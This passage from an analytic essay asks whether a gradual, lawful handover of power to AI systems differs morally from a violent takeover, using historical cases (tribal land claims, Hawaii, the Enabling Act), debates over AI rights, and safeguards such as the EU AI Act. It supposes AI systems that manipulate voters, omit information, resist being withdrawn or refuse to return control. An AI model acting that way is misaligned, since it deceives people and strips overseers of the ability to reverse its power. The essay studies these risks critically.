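The Indian Claims Commission Act (U.S. Congress, 1946) replaced these special laws with a single tribunal. It let tribes bring claims that would arise if their treaties were revised for "fraud, duress, unconscionable consideration" or mistake, and claims based on "fair and honorable dealings" that no existing rule of law recognised. It also lifted all time limits on old wrongs but gave tribes only five years to file. The court in *Western (Old Settler) Cherokee Indians ex rel. Owen v. United States* (Midpage) noted that some of these claims would have failed under the usual doctrines of law and equity.

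These grounds were generous, but the Commission applied them cautiously. In a case published by Justia, it found that the United States had paid a tribe $1.23 an acre in 1891 for land worth up to $1.75, and called this price, about 70% of the land's value, somewhat inadequate but not unconscionable. Payment settled a claim permanently, and the Commission could reduce it by some of what the government had spent on the tribe over the years, though Congress barred it from deducting the cost of the tribe's own removal.

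EBSCO lists Congress's motives as guilt, concern about America's image in the Cold War, and a hope among some conservatives that settling old claims would help end the government's special obligations to tribes. The Commission was supposed to last about ten years, but the U.S. Code (2004) gives its closing date as September 30, 1978. By then it had awarded about $818 million.

It could award only money, and it normally paid what the land had been worth when the tribe lost it, without interest. At 5% simple interest, $1 million owed since 1870 would have grown to $6 million by 1970.

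In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court treated the loss of the Black Hills as a taking of property under the Constitution, so the award to the Sioux included interest. It came to more than $100 million, of which about $17 million was for the land. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills back, and the fund has since grown to more than $1 billion.

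Congress can return land, as it did in 1970 when it gave about 48,000 acres around Blue Lake, in New Mexico, back to the people of Taos Pueblo. They regard the lake as sacred and had refused money for the land.

### Hawaii

In 1887 an armed group, mostly of American and European residents, forced King Kalākaua of Hawaii to sign a constitution that stripped him of most of his power. His sister and successor, Liliʻuokalani, wanted to replace that constitution. In January 1893 a committee representing sugar planters, financiers and missionaries' descendants deposed her. In *Public Law 103-150* (1993), the U.S. Congress stated that the American minister, John L. Stevens, had conspired with the committee and had armed American forces land near her palace. Congress found that the insurrection would have failed without that support.

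The queen yielded in writing before any battle began. She said she did so under protest, to avoid loss of life, and only until the United States reinstated her. She deliberately yielded to the United States rather than to the new Provisional Government. In 1895, while held prisoner by the government that had replaced her, she signed a formal abdication. She later wrote that she signed it to save her imprisoned supporters. If the abdication were a treaty, her consent would now have no effect under Article 51.

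Unusually, the United States government acknowledged responsibility within a year. President Grover Cleveland sent an investigator, and in December 1893 he told Congress that the United States had committed an act of war and should repair the wrong. The Provisional Government refused to step down, and Cleveland did not use force to remove it, but his finding helped to delay annexation.

In 1897 Hawaiian opponents of annexation collected more than 21,000 signatures, when the census counted about 39,500 people of full or part Hawaiian descent. Supporters of annexation never won the two-thirds Senate vote needed to ratify a treaty. In 1898, during the war with Spain, they instead passed a joint resolution, which needed only a majority in each house. The Republic of Hawaii handed over 1.8 million acres of the former kingdom's land, and Native Hawaiians received no compensation.

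In 1959, 94% of those who voted in Hawaii supported becoming an American state. The ballot offered only statehood or remaining a territory, so the vote is good evidence that they preferred statehood to territorial status but poor evidence about independence. Most of the electorate also descended from people who had arrived during or after the monarchy's final decades.

Congress apologised in 1993 for the overthrow of the Hawaiian Kingdom a hundred years earlier, but added that the resolution was not meant to settle any claim. During the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *100th Anniversary of the Overthrow of the Hawaiian Kingdom* (1993), Senator Slade Gorton warned that the resolution's logical consequence would be independence. Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii replied that it was a simple apology. The Supreme Court took much the same view in 2009, holding that the apology did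 not stop the state from selling the former kingdom's land. In a submission published by the CCPR Centre, Native Hawaiians ask what the United States has restored since.

### The Enabling Act

The closest precedent for the twentieth act is the law Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, passed on March 23, 1933. It let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament for four years, including laws that departed from the constitution.

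Hitler became chancellor in January. After an arsonist burned the Reichstag building in February, an emergency decree suspended freedom of speech and assembly and let the police hold people without trial. The police arrested Communist deputies or drove them into hiding. At the March election the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote, which left them well short of the two-thirds of deputies they needed to change the constitution.

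The deputies met in an opera house with stormtroopers in the corridors and a crowd outside demanding the act. None of the 81 Communists could attend, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were missing, some in custody. Göring, who presided, lowered the quorum by not counting the Communists. Richard Evans, in *The Coming of the Third Reich* (2003), says Göring had no legal right to do so. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with every Social Democrat present voting against it.

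The act depended more on the Catholic Centre Party and its Bavarian ally than on the arrests. If all 107 missing deputies had attended and voted no, the act would still have won 444 of 645 votes, or 69%. If the two parties, which had 92 seats between them, had voted no that day, it would have got about 352 of 538 votes, or 65%, just short of two-thirds.

The Centre's leader, Ludwig Kaas, told his colleagues that refusing would have unpleasant consequences for the party, and that the government would carry out its plans by other means if it lost the vote. He also relied on Hitler's promises to respect the churches and the courts. Hitler had agreed to put assurances in a letter, but it never arrived. The Centre's votes came from fear, a false promise and a belief that refusing would not stop the government, any one of which would cast doubt on its consent.

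The act was due to expire in 1937, and the government could not use it to abolish the two houses of parliament or reduce the president's powers. But by July 1933 the Nazis had banned or dissolved every other party, and nobody was left to enforce these limits. The Nazis abolished the upper house in 1934, and Hitler took over the president's powers when Paul von Hindenburg died that August. The Reichstag, by then entirely under Nazi control, renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

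The Allies repealed the Enabling Act in September 1945. In 1957 West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court called the act a stage in the revolutionary establishment of Nazi tyranny. It still held that Hitler's government had validly made a treaty with the Vatican under the act, because the new distribution of power had taken hold in practice.

### Why the stronger side wanted signatures

In all three cases the stronger side could probably have taken what it wanted without any agreement, but a signature or a vote made the transfer easier for other people to accept. German judges and civil servants could tell themselves that they were still obeying the law, and Congress could treat the Republic of Hawaii as a government entitled to give the islands away. The courts then made these agreements more useful to the stronger side by declining to examine how they were obtained, as the Supreme Court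 did in the Klamath case.

Undoing a transfer made under pressure usually took a stronger outsider with a reason to act, as the Allies had in Germany and Congress sometimes had for the tribes. Cleveland's finding about Hawaii was quick and accurate but did not restore the queen, so recognizing the pressure earlier would not always have helped.

These three cases exaggerate the pattern somewhat, because writers tend to remember the wrongs that lasted. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are a counterexample. Soviet troops occupied them in 1940, and parliaments chosen from single lists of approved candidates asked to join the Soviet Union. The United States and several other countries refused to recognise the annexation, and all three states regained their independence in 1991, though only after 51 years and the near-collapse of the Soviet Union. Their people still knew how to run schools, farms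 and police forces, but a population might lose those skills during a long handover to AI.

### How far the comparison reaches

All of these transfers were between groups of humans, with armed men present or close by, so they are not evidence that people would be coerced in a handover where nobody threatened them. Barnett could condemn the overthrow in Hawaii and the arrests in Germany as readily as his critics do, because both involved force and lawbreaking.

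The human relationship between the two sides also affected what happened later. According to EBSCO, Native American soldiers' service in the Second World War increased public sympathy for letting tribes sue. Descendants of the winners and the losers had become citizens of the same country, and some of the winners' descendants felt ashamed. Nobody knows whether AI systems that held final say would respond to anything similar. But they might be easier to deal with than settlers or Nazis, because their makers could try to build them without a desire for land or power and with a willingness to give control back.

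Jefferson's use of debt is the part of this history that most resembles a nominally peaceful handover. Customers willingly bought goods on credit and paid off what they owed with land. Without the threat to seize a whole country, the sales would have passed Barnett's test of violence and illegality, even though Jefferson had planned the debts to get the land.

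## Is a gradual loss of power morally different from a violent takeover?

Barnett condemns takeovers that rely on stormtroopers or warships, but he asks his critics what would be wrong with a loss of power that happened without such force and left people living well.

He makes his fullest case in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025). He would not call a loss of power peaceful if AI systems stole humanity's wealth, heated the atmosphere until people died, later turned hostile, or subverted law and politics so completely that humans lost all their rights.

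Duvenaud reads the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution as a warning. Barnett stresses that the new wealth mostly did not come at the landowners' expense, so a group can lose its dominance without its members becoming worse off.

Barnett expects humans to gain from AIs, because trade can benefit both sides even when they want different things. He imagines AIs with legal personhood taking jobs and exchanging their work for human property and services. AIs that could not own or refuse anything would have a reason to rebel.

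He also thinks AIs may deserve a share of power for their own sake. He compares them with children because he thinks running on silicon is no reason to treat an AI with similar mental capacities differently. He imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and brainwash it whenever it wants something else. Most people would be horrified, but he thinks AI developers plan to treat AIs similarly. Schwitzgebel and Garza's *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* defends a similar principle, that one being deserves less moral consideration than another only if some relevant difference explains why.

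Finally, Barnett points out that the rest of society could easily rob or kill any one person, but people do not live in constant fear, because the law protects them. He thinks laws could protect humans from stronger AIs in the same way.

### What happened to the aristocrats

Barnett took his example from the blogger Beren, who drew a gloomier lesson from it in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, and newcomers often built them from small investments. Even a landowner who had invested in every existing business would have missed most of the growth. Beren adds that the aristocracy's decline was violent in many countries.

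In the comments, one reader noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another mentioned the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty, and replied that "you notice the royals who made it not the royals who didn't." That objection is fair, because Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles in the eighteenth century, and nobody in the discussion knew what became of most of their families.

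Lukas Finnveden replied to Barnett that industrial workers gained on the aristocrats by earning wages, but AIs are easy to copy, so competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them. He added that humans would start out owning everything. Barnett answered that freed slaves gained some independence through paid work, that AIs might earn more than subsistence for a while, and that subsistence wages are not wrong in themselves. If Finnveden is right, though, the power most people lost would go to the few humans who owned the AIs.

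The aristocrats also kept some political power, which humans might lose. They gave up their privileges but remained citizens, and in Britain many kept seats in the House of Lords. Their power fell towards an equal share, whereas citizens would have no final say after the twentieth act.

### Who writes the law afterwards?

In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Ian Turner asked Barnett what "peacefully and lawfully" could mean once humans had also lost control over the use of force and the legal system. Barnett replied that legal structures could protect people's property and freedom even if AI systems were collectively much stronger. Turner then asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitats.

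Barnett's comparison with ordinary life is partly right. A person is safe among stronger strangers partly because those strangers rely on the same laws. A neighbour who let a mob take her house would be less secure in his own. AIs that owned property might hesitate to seize human property in case other AIs seized theirs. But a society can enforce property law strictly among its members and deny its protection to everyone else, as humans do with animals and as slave-owning states did with enslaved people.

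Whether a handover is lawful also depends on the law at the time. Barnett points out that because AIs currently have no legal rights, almost any step they took towards independence would break the law, just as a fourteen-year-old who runs away to earn a living breaks it without hurting anyone. This helps his case in one respect, because a lawful handover could not begin until humans had changed the law. Afterwards, the requirement protects people much less, because AI systems that ran the courts could lawfully abolish the right of appeal.

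Barnett himself makes the best argument against relying on such protection. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, he says that AIs would need protection from harm and also rights that let them speak up for themselves and pursue their own interests, as human adults do. Humans living under an AI government would need the same rights for the same reason.

### Buying the farmland

A commenter asked Barnett about a scenario in which AIs legally buy up farmland and use it for something else, leaving many people unable to feed themselves within months or years. Others worried that AIs could come to own all the water. Barnett said he would consider it bad if a large share of humanity became destitute and died, whoever caused it. He thinks this is unlikely, given the abundance he expects from AI. He mentions that people could live on the kinds of income retirees have, gifts from family or charity, or jobs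 where customers prefer a human.

His optimism depends on what happens to prices. Suppose humans own capital worth 100, earn 5% a year and spend it all, while AIs start with 1, earn 20% and reinvest everything. After thirty years the AIs own about 237, or 70% of the total, and after fifty years they own 99%. The humans still have their 100 and their income of 5, so nobody has taken anything from them. If food costs the same, they are as well off as before. But if the AIs want farmland for data centres, they can outbid the farmers, and the same income buys less food.

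*Poverty and Famines* (1981), by the economist Amartya Sen, shows how people can starve without anyone stealing from them. Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943 did not come mainly from a shortage of food. Wartime spending enriched people in Calcutta and drove up the price of rice until farm labourers could not afford it. Some died in front of well-stocked shops that the state was protecting. Other scholars think the harvest was worse than Sen believed.

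Barnett would condemn a lawful famine, so legality and the absence of violence are not his only standards. He relies on a prediction that people will be well off. If that prediction failed after a handover, they would no longer have the power to change the law that let it happen.

### Children and copies

Someone can defend human control without claiming that being made of silicon matters morally. Barnett imagines robots that behave and feel exactly as humans do, and he sees no reason to fear them getting rich lawfully. One critic agreed but thought that people, as the robots' creators, would still be responsible for how they turned out. If an oracle told us that the babies in a particular nursery would one day run the world, we would take unusual care in raising them.

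Another commenter pointed out that companies shape what their AIs want. He thought that if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had legal status, Anthropic could get it to sign away its rights just by asking nicely. If so, companies can manufacture an AI's consent much more thoroughly than a person's, and giving such AIs rights could mainly increase their makers' power.

The comparison with children also doesn't justify a handover, because treating AIs as equals would give them a vote but not the final say. A child may grow up to be rich or become prime minister, but no democracy lets anyone hold power that voters can never take back.

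Bentham's Bulldog suggests that equal votes could still give AIs control if they became numerous enough. But a company, unlike parents, could add a million voters in the week before an election by copying an AI, so the number of votes would depend on who could afford the computers to run the copies.

### Three things people could lose

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, clarifies the dispute by separating three meanings of "disempowerment". Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, unlike a basketball coach's power over how the team trains, which the players have agreed to and benefit from. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, including getting food and shelter and forming friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

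People in Barnett's peaceful world would be largely disenfranchised but, he hopes, not incapacitated. Whether they were dominated would depend partly on whether they had validly agreed to the arrangement. Bales describes an extreme version in which humans keep a flourishing Earth while AI systems shape the rest of the galaxy. He leaves open whether humans would count as disempowered in that case.

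Bales also argues that the usual arguments that AI will take over need further strong assumptions to establish the worst outcomes, even if AI systems gain a lot of power and do not care about human welfare. For example, systems with modest goals would have little reason to take everything. They would have reason to control human labour only at a middling level of ability, when they could overpower people but still needed their work or were at risk from their resistance. Trade might also serve them better than force. Bales considers the evidence for the strongest assumptions speculative.

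His doubts weaken the case for expecting a violent takeover more than the case for expecting a gradual handover. Even if every AI system had modest goals, people could become disenfranchised because a parliament voted to give the systems power. His doubts do count against the further claim that people would then starve.

The terms of a peaceful bargain can also depend on who would win a war. Suppose humans and AIs both want resources worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of them, and the AIs would have a 95% chance of winning the rest. Fighting is then worth 76 to the AIs (0.95 × 80) and 4 to the humans. Both sides would do better with any split that gave humans between 4 and 24. Barnett is therefore right that rational rivals usually prefer a deal to a war, but humans might get only 5 of the 100. If the humans wrongly thought they had an even chance of winning, they would hold out for at least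 40, which is more than the AIs would concede, and war might follow.

### Force and consent

The absence of force and the presence of valid consent are separate questions, so there are four kinds of handover.

| | Valid consent | No valid consent |
|---|---|---|
| **No force** | An informed country votes for a handover that it could have refused | A country votes for a handover because the supplier falsely says that it can reverse it |
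| **Force** | A people living under a dictator freely ask AI systems to overthrow him | AI systems seize the ministries and arrest the members of parliament |

Few people object to the top left cell, apart from those who think humans should never give up final control. Almost everyone condemns the bottom right. The bottom left is less familiar, but Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is very different from a democracy's. Force is not always worse than its absence, since surgery can be better for a patient than no surgery.

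Barnett and his critics disagree most about the top right. Deceptive persuasion leads there, and so can lost leverage or a controlled upbringing. One way to judge these cases is to ask which familiar wrong, if any, each most resembles.

A burglar who empties a house while the family is on holiday wrongs them without using force or threats. So the absence of force cannot by itself make a transfer acceptable, and Barnett accepts this when he refuses to call stolen wealth peaceful. But the burglar knows that the family has not agreed, whereas in the imaginary country parliament passed every act by a proper majority.

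Fraud fits better when someone has lied, because its victims hand over their property willingly. A researcher who works on controlling AI told Barnett that he would still be scared of AIs that never broke a law, but that most of his worry about disempowerment would go away if they also never lied. On his view, honesty matters as much as non-violence. But fraud requires someone who knows that the statement is false or does not care whether it is true. If the budget system left out the disadvantages of the twentieth act without anyone intending it to, the case would be closer to what lawyers call innocent misrepresentation, where the misled party can often undo the deal but nobody has cheated.

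A handover produced by competition or habit, without lies, may look more like ordinary social change. Many European churches lost most of their congregations in the twentieth century. No one voted for this, and the clergy were sorry about it, but the people who stayed at home did not wrong them, because the churches had no right to a full building. Anyone who misses the services can also go back. Citizens of a democracy do have a right to a say in their government, and they cannot get it back after the last step of a handover. The early steps therefore strongly resemble ordinary social change, but the last step does so much less.

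Handovers of this kind are perhaps most like finding a lost wallet. A woman who picks one up in the street has not stolen it or tricked anyone, but it does not belong to her, and if she refuses to return it when the owner asks, she becomes something close to a thief. Similarly, AI systems could come to hold power without anyone having done wrong, and people might be content with this for years. The wrong would begin when people asked for control of their courts back and the systems, or the company behind them, refused.

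Barnett could object that political power is not property, and that AIs with moral status would be entitled to some of it. That would justify AIs having a share of power, but not refusing to give any back. Bales suggests that once many AIs with moral status existed, AI control of a society of humans and AIs could be just, but he adds that this would not make it desirable to create them.

Refusing to reverse a handover would also require force, or at least a readiness to use it. For example, someone would have to keep the new human judges out of the courthouse. A handover may therefore look peaceful only because nobody has yet tried to reverse it.

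### The difference that killing makes

Someone could accept that such a handover wrongs people and still think that a violent one is far worse. People killed in a takeover lose everything and can never be compensated or regain their vote, while survivors can protest, change their minds and sometimes recover what they lost, as the people of the Baltic states did after fifty-one years. Almost anyone would choose a government that had tricked its way into power over one that had killed a third of the population. This is a strong reason to treat the two kinds of takeover as morally different.

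The same reasoning applies to deaths that come later. One of Barnett's critics imagines AIs that take over without violence, decide that humans use too many resources, and lawfully reduce the population to a few people in something like a nature reserve. Barnett would not call that peaceful, but his definition includes the eventual outcome, and a parliament can choose only how a takeover begins.

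Suppose a violent takeover would kill 5% of the world's eight billion people, or 400 million. If a gradual handover had a 10% chance of eventually killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 800 million. By this measure, the gradual handover would be better only if that chance were below 5%. These invented numbers favor the violent takeover because they leave out any later deaths it might cause, and AIs that had killed to gain power would probably be more dangerous afterwards too. Still, people would need to be fairly confident about what follows before judging a gradual handover better because it starts without killing.

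Violence also affects how people may justifiably respond. A country under attack may shoot back, but citizens who think an election was unfair should normally go to court or campaign for the next one. This restraint is sensible while courts and elections still work, but in a gradual handover people could keep to it until neither made any difference.

### Would a gradual handover stay gradual?

Some critics doubt that power would slip away as quietly as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects some people to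 depend on AI companies for their living while others lose jobs or freedom to them, and thinks the two groups could become political enemies. Europe, China and the United States would also take different paths because their institutions differ.

He therefore expects a more turbulent future, possibly including revolts or wars. If he is right, a gradual loss of power might still lead to killing, because humans could kill one another over it.

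Jedlička's examples show that people resist new machines, but not that resistance works. The British government crushed the machine-breakers, and he accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. The writers did better partly because the studios needed them, and automation removes that kind of leverage. He also says that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, and he does not claim to predict which will happen. His criticism is most useful as a warning against treating the gradual scenarios as the default.

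The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the change will be fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them, and he stresses the big gap between models and products. He and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work. They also expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

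Models have improved greatly since this argument was first made in 2025, but that does not refute a claim about adoption. At the pace recorded in the Census Bureau's survey, AI would take about thirteen more years to reach every American firm, although adoption often speeds up partway through.

However, a slow transition doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. The real disagreement is over whether people will keep the supervising jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think that firms that pay for careful oversight will be at a competitive disadvantage, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that firms will want oversight because uncontrolled systems are bad for business. Both could be right in different industries. An airline that loses a plane suffers immediately, but a welfare office that wrongly refuses claims may save money for years.

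## Which safeguards would make agreement to a handover more reliable?

A welfare office that saves money by wrongly refusing claims has little reason to pay for careful supervisors, so a country may have to require them. The table lists this and other safeguards with the defects they address.

| What could make the agreement unreliable | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| A persuader misleads people, hides its purpose or swamps them with claims | Rules against manipulation, disclosure, limits on speed and length |
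| People approve every step but never the total | A vote on the destination |
| A majority forms briefly, under influence | Supermajorities and waiting periods |
| People can no longer do without the systems | Expiry dates and tests of reversal |
| One parliament gives away its successors' power to choose | Powers that parliament cannot delegate |
| Refusing means losing to a rival | Rules that bind the rival too |
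| Nobody notices the loss of influence | Regular measurement |

Most of these safeguards are easy to operate when parliament passes the first handover act, but they matter most around the twentieth, when the state has few alternatives left.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if four conditions hold:

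1. Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, supplies it for use there or uses it.
2. The system uses one of these techniques.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

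Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only if this distorts behaviour and causes significant harm.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, interpret the first ban as covering manipulation that nobody intended, because a system can learn manipulative techniques in training. The ban could therefore apply to a budget system that had learned to leave out the case for human officials, even if nobody had committed fraud. The Commission also notes that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

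The significant-harm condition is a much bigger obstacle. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and accepts that wider harm to society can add to these. It usually treats long-lasting or irreversible harm as significant, but losing a say in government is not one of the main kinds it lists. If a supplier tricked voters into a handover that left them healthy and rich, as Barnett expects people to be, a regulator might find no significant harm. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines.

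The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate and respectful of people's ability to judge. A supplier could therefore use better chatbots than anyone else's to argue for the twentieth act, as long as it did so honestly. That seems right, because banning effective arguments would damage consent more than allowing them would.

The Act is weakest against the state. Each EU country decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies, and the Act does not apply to purely military systems such as automatic air defences.

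A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce these bans for most AI systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Companies that make the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation and loss of control, among other risks. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, people can report suspected breaches through a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool.

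No authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into manipulated sexual images on X under another law, the Digital Services Act.

The newest part of Article 5 sets a stricter test of consent than the rules on manipulation do. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that since December 2 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". If a country applied that standard to a handover, it could not treat nineteen earlier votes as agreement to the twentieth act, because consent would have to be specific.

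### Disclosure and speed limits

Since August 2026, EU law has also required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest this is not enough, so a law for campaigns about a handover should require persuaders to disclose their purpose. It could also limit how fast and how much AI writes, since AI's lead over well-prepared debaters disappeared when it was held to human speed and length.

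These are inferences from experiments on ordinary policies, and nobody has tested such a law. It would be hard to enforce against people who run a model on their own computers, and a speed limit would also slow chatbots that answer questions honestly. Parliament could more easily apply both rules to the briefings its own members receive.

### Voting on the destination

If parliament voted on the whole series of acts together, it would see that all three regions lose overall, even though each act passes on its own. Parliament cannot vote on acts that nobody has drafted yet, but it can set a limit, such as a list of decisions that must stay with humans, and compare the total change with that limit before voting on each new act.

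Denmark's constitution has required something similar for transfers of power to international bodies since 1953. Under section 20, five-sixths of all members of parliament must agree. If a bill wins only an ordinary majority, the government can put it to a referendum. In 1992, the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, won the votes of 130 of the 179 members, 20 short of five-sixths. Voters then rejected the treaty by 50.7% to 49.3%. Because the rule let voters refuse, the government negotiated better terms, with exemptions including one from the single currency, and 56.7% of voters accepted them in 1993.

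Section 20's safeguard did not apply in 2008, because the Danish government's lawyers concluded that the EU's Lisbon Treaty transferred no new powers of the kind the section covers. Parliament approved the treaty by an ordinary majority, and in 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a citizens' challenge. An AI supplier's lawyers could similarly argue that each act only delegates a task.

### Supermajorities and waiting periods

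In the referendum imagined earlier, 40% of voters supported the twentieth act before a persuasive AI talked to the other 60%. The supplier would need to convert 17% of those opponents to win a simple majority, 44% to reach two-thirds and 72% to reach five-sixths. At the 48% conversion rate AI achieved in the experiments, the supplier would reach two-thirds but not five-sixths.

A second vote ten months later would counter a single burst of persuasion, because most of the effect had faded by then. Sweden has a similar rule for its fundamental laws, which parliament can change only by passing the same text twice with a general election in between. A second vote would do much less against a supplier whose chatbots voters use every day.

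A supermajority should be required only for giving power away. If taking it back also required a five-sixths vote, slightly more than a sixth of the members could keep the AI systems in power against everyone else's wishes.

### Expiry dates

If an act approving a handover has an expiry date, the supplier must win a vote to keep it, rather than people who regret it having to win a vote to end it.

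After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and put an expiry date on section 215, which let investigators demand business records. Congress renewed the section several times. From 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and the public learned of this only from a leak in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the section lapsed in March 2020 because the two houses and the president could not agree on another renewal. The expiry date forced Congress to reconsider the section, but for seven years the public did not know what Congress was renewing.

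Expiry dates don't work as a safeguard once the people who benefit from a law control the vote on renewing it, as the Reichstag's renewals of the Enabling Act showed.

### Tests of reversal

Parliament cannot let an act lapse if only AI can do the work. To check that people still can, it could make the tax office choose audits without AI for one month every year. Since January 2025, EU law has had a milder version of this rule for banks, which must have tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports their critical functions. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well such plans work in an emergency.

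Suppose, as before, that each act has an independent 5% chance of being irreversible. A country that passes all twenty without testing has a 26% chance of having at least two acts it cannot reverse. If it tests each act before passing the next, and stops at the first failure, it can never have more than one. But this assumes that the tests are reliable, and an act that passes its test in the third year may fail in the twelfth because the clerks have retired. The supplier might also cooperate with a month's trial but resist a permanent withdrawal. Some systems, such as air defences, are too dangerous to switch off for a test.

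Appeals to a human official can serve some of the same purposes every day, because they keep people in practice and show how often the systems are wrong. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends an impartial review with published deadlines and the power to correct both the decision and the rule behind it. However, Abiri defines legitimacy as the public's belief that power is rightful. The granddaughter's generation could hold that belief about a system they could not remove, so their acceptance would not replace the tests.

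### Powers that parliament cannot give away

The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution remembered the Enabling Act, and in Article 79 they prohibited any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court has used the article to limit transfers of power. In a 2011 case about rescue loans for other eurozone countries, the court allowed the loans but held that parliament must keep control of fundamental budget decisions and could not give up that control through open-ended commitments. Under that reasoning, a German parliament probably could not pass the twentieth act.

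The same court enforces the procedure for transfers that the constitution does allow. In 2020 it struck down a law that moved patent cases to a new international court, because the transfer needed the votes of two-thirds of the whole parliament and only about 35 members had been present. Parliament passed the law again that November with enough votes.

A comparable American rule has been much weaker. The US Supreme Court has only twice struck down acts of Congress for giving the president too much lawmaking power, both times in 1935.

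The German rule has lasted for more than 75 years, but always with independent human judges to enforce it. It would have to stop a handover before AI systems gained the final say over the courts, because afterwards those systems would decide what the constitution meant.

### Rules that bind the rivals

In the game between Ash and Birch, a fine of more than one point would remove the gain from automating, and both firms would get 3 points instead of 2. If regulators caught only one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed four points.

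The AI Act works partly like this, because it can apply to companies outside the EU that sell AI there, as Mondaq's *Enforcement And Transparency Obligations Under The EU AI Act Are Now In Effect* explains. It will also require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that decide who gets welfare benefits. But in 2026 EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, as part of an effort to simplify rules for business, so the economic pressure that a collective rule is meant to relieve can also weaken the rule.

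Usually, nobody can impose the fine on a state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies could be the ones whose people have the least influence. They propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI systems owning assets, along with the taxes on AI discussed earlier. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it.

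Inspections could still help if the rivals are in a stag hunt. With the earlier figures, inspectors would have to make each side more than two-thirds confident that the other would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the two sides would also need a way to punish cheating.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how much influence people still have. In the economy, they would measure AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would measure what share of widely read or watched material humans create and how close people's relationships with AI have become. In politics, they would track how complex laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

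Sahoo goes further and proposes an index of human influence over culture, with a penalty attached. It combines four scores:

Index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The first three scores measure how much humans still create culture, choose what spreads and talk to one another rather than to AI. The fourth measures how varied AI's output is compared with human culture. The weights add up to 1. If any score fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months, regulators would have to review the cause, and the companies responsible for the AI systems would bear the burden of proof.

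This trigger compares each score only with the previous year's, so it has the same weakness as voters who compare each act only with the last. If the limit were 5 points, a score could fall by 4 points every year, from 90 to 30 in fifteen years, without causing a review. A trigger that compared each score with its original level would go off in the second year.

Sahoo proposes that assemblies of citizens chosen by lot set limits and make binding rules for new kinds of cultural AI before companies release them. Sahoo thinks elections, boycotts and public consultations come too late, because by then AI may have shaped what people want. But AI may also have shaped what new assembly members want, since they would come from the same population. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state with the power to protect culture from AI also gains power over how its citizens understand the world.

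They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for each person's interests. Every voter could then have her own expert, which would help with one-sided persuasion. But if all the delegates ran on the supplier's model, they could share its blind spots, as the five lawyers might. Kulveit and colleagues do not present any of these ideas as sufficient. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

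### Do safeguards cost too much?

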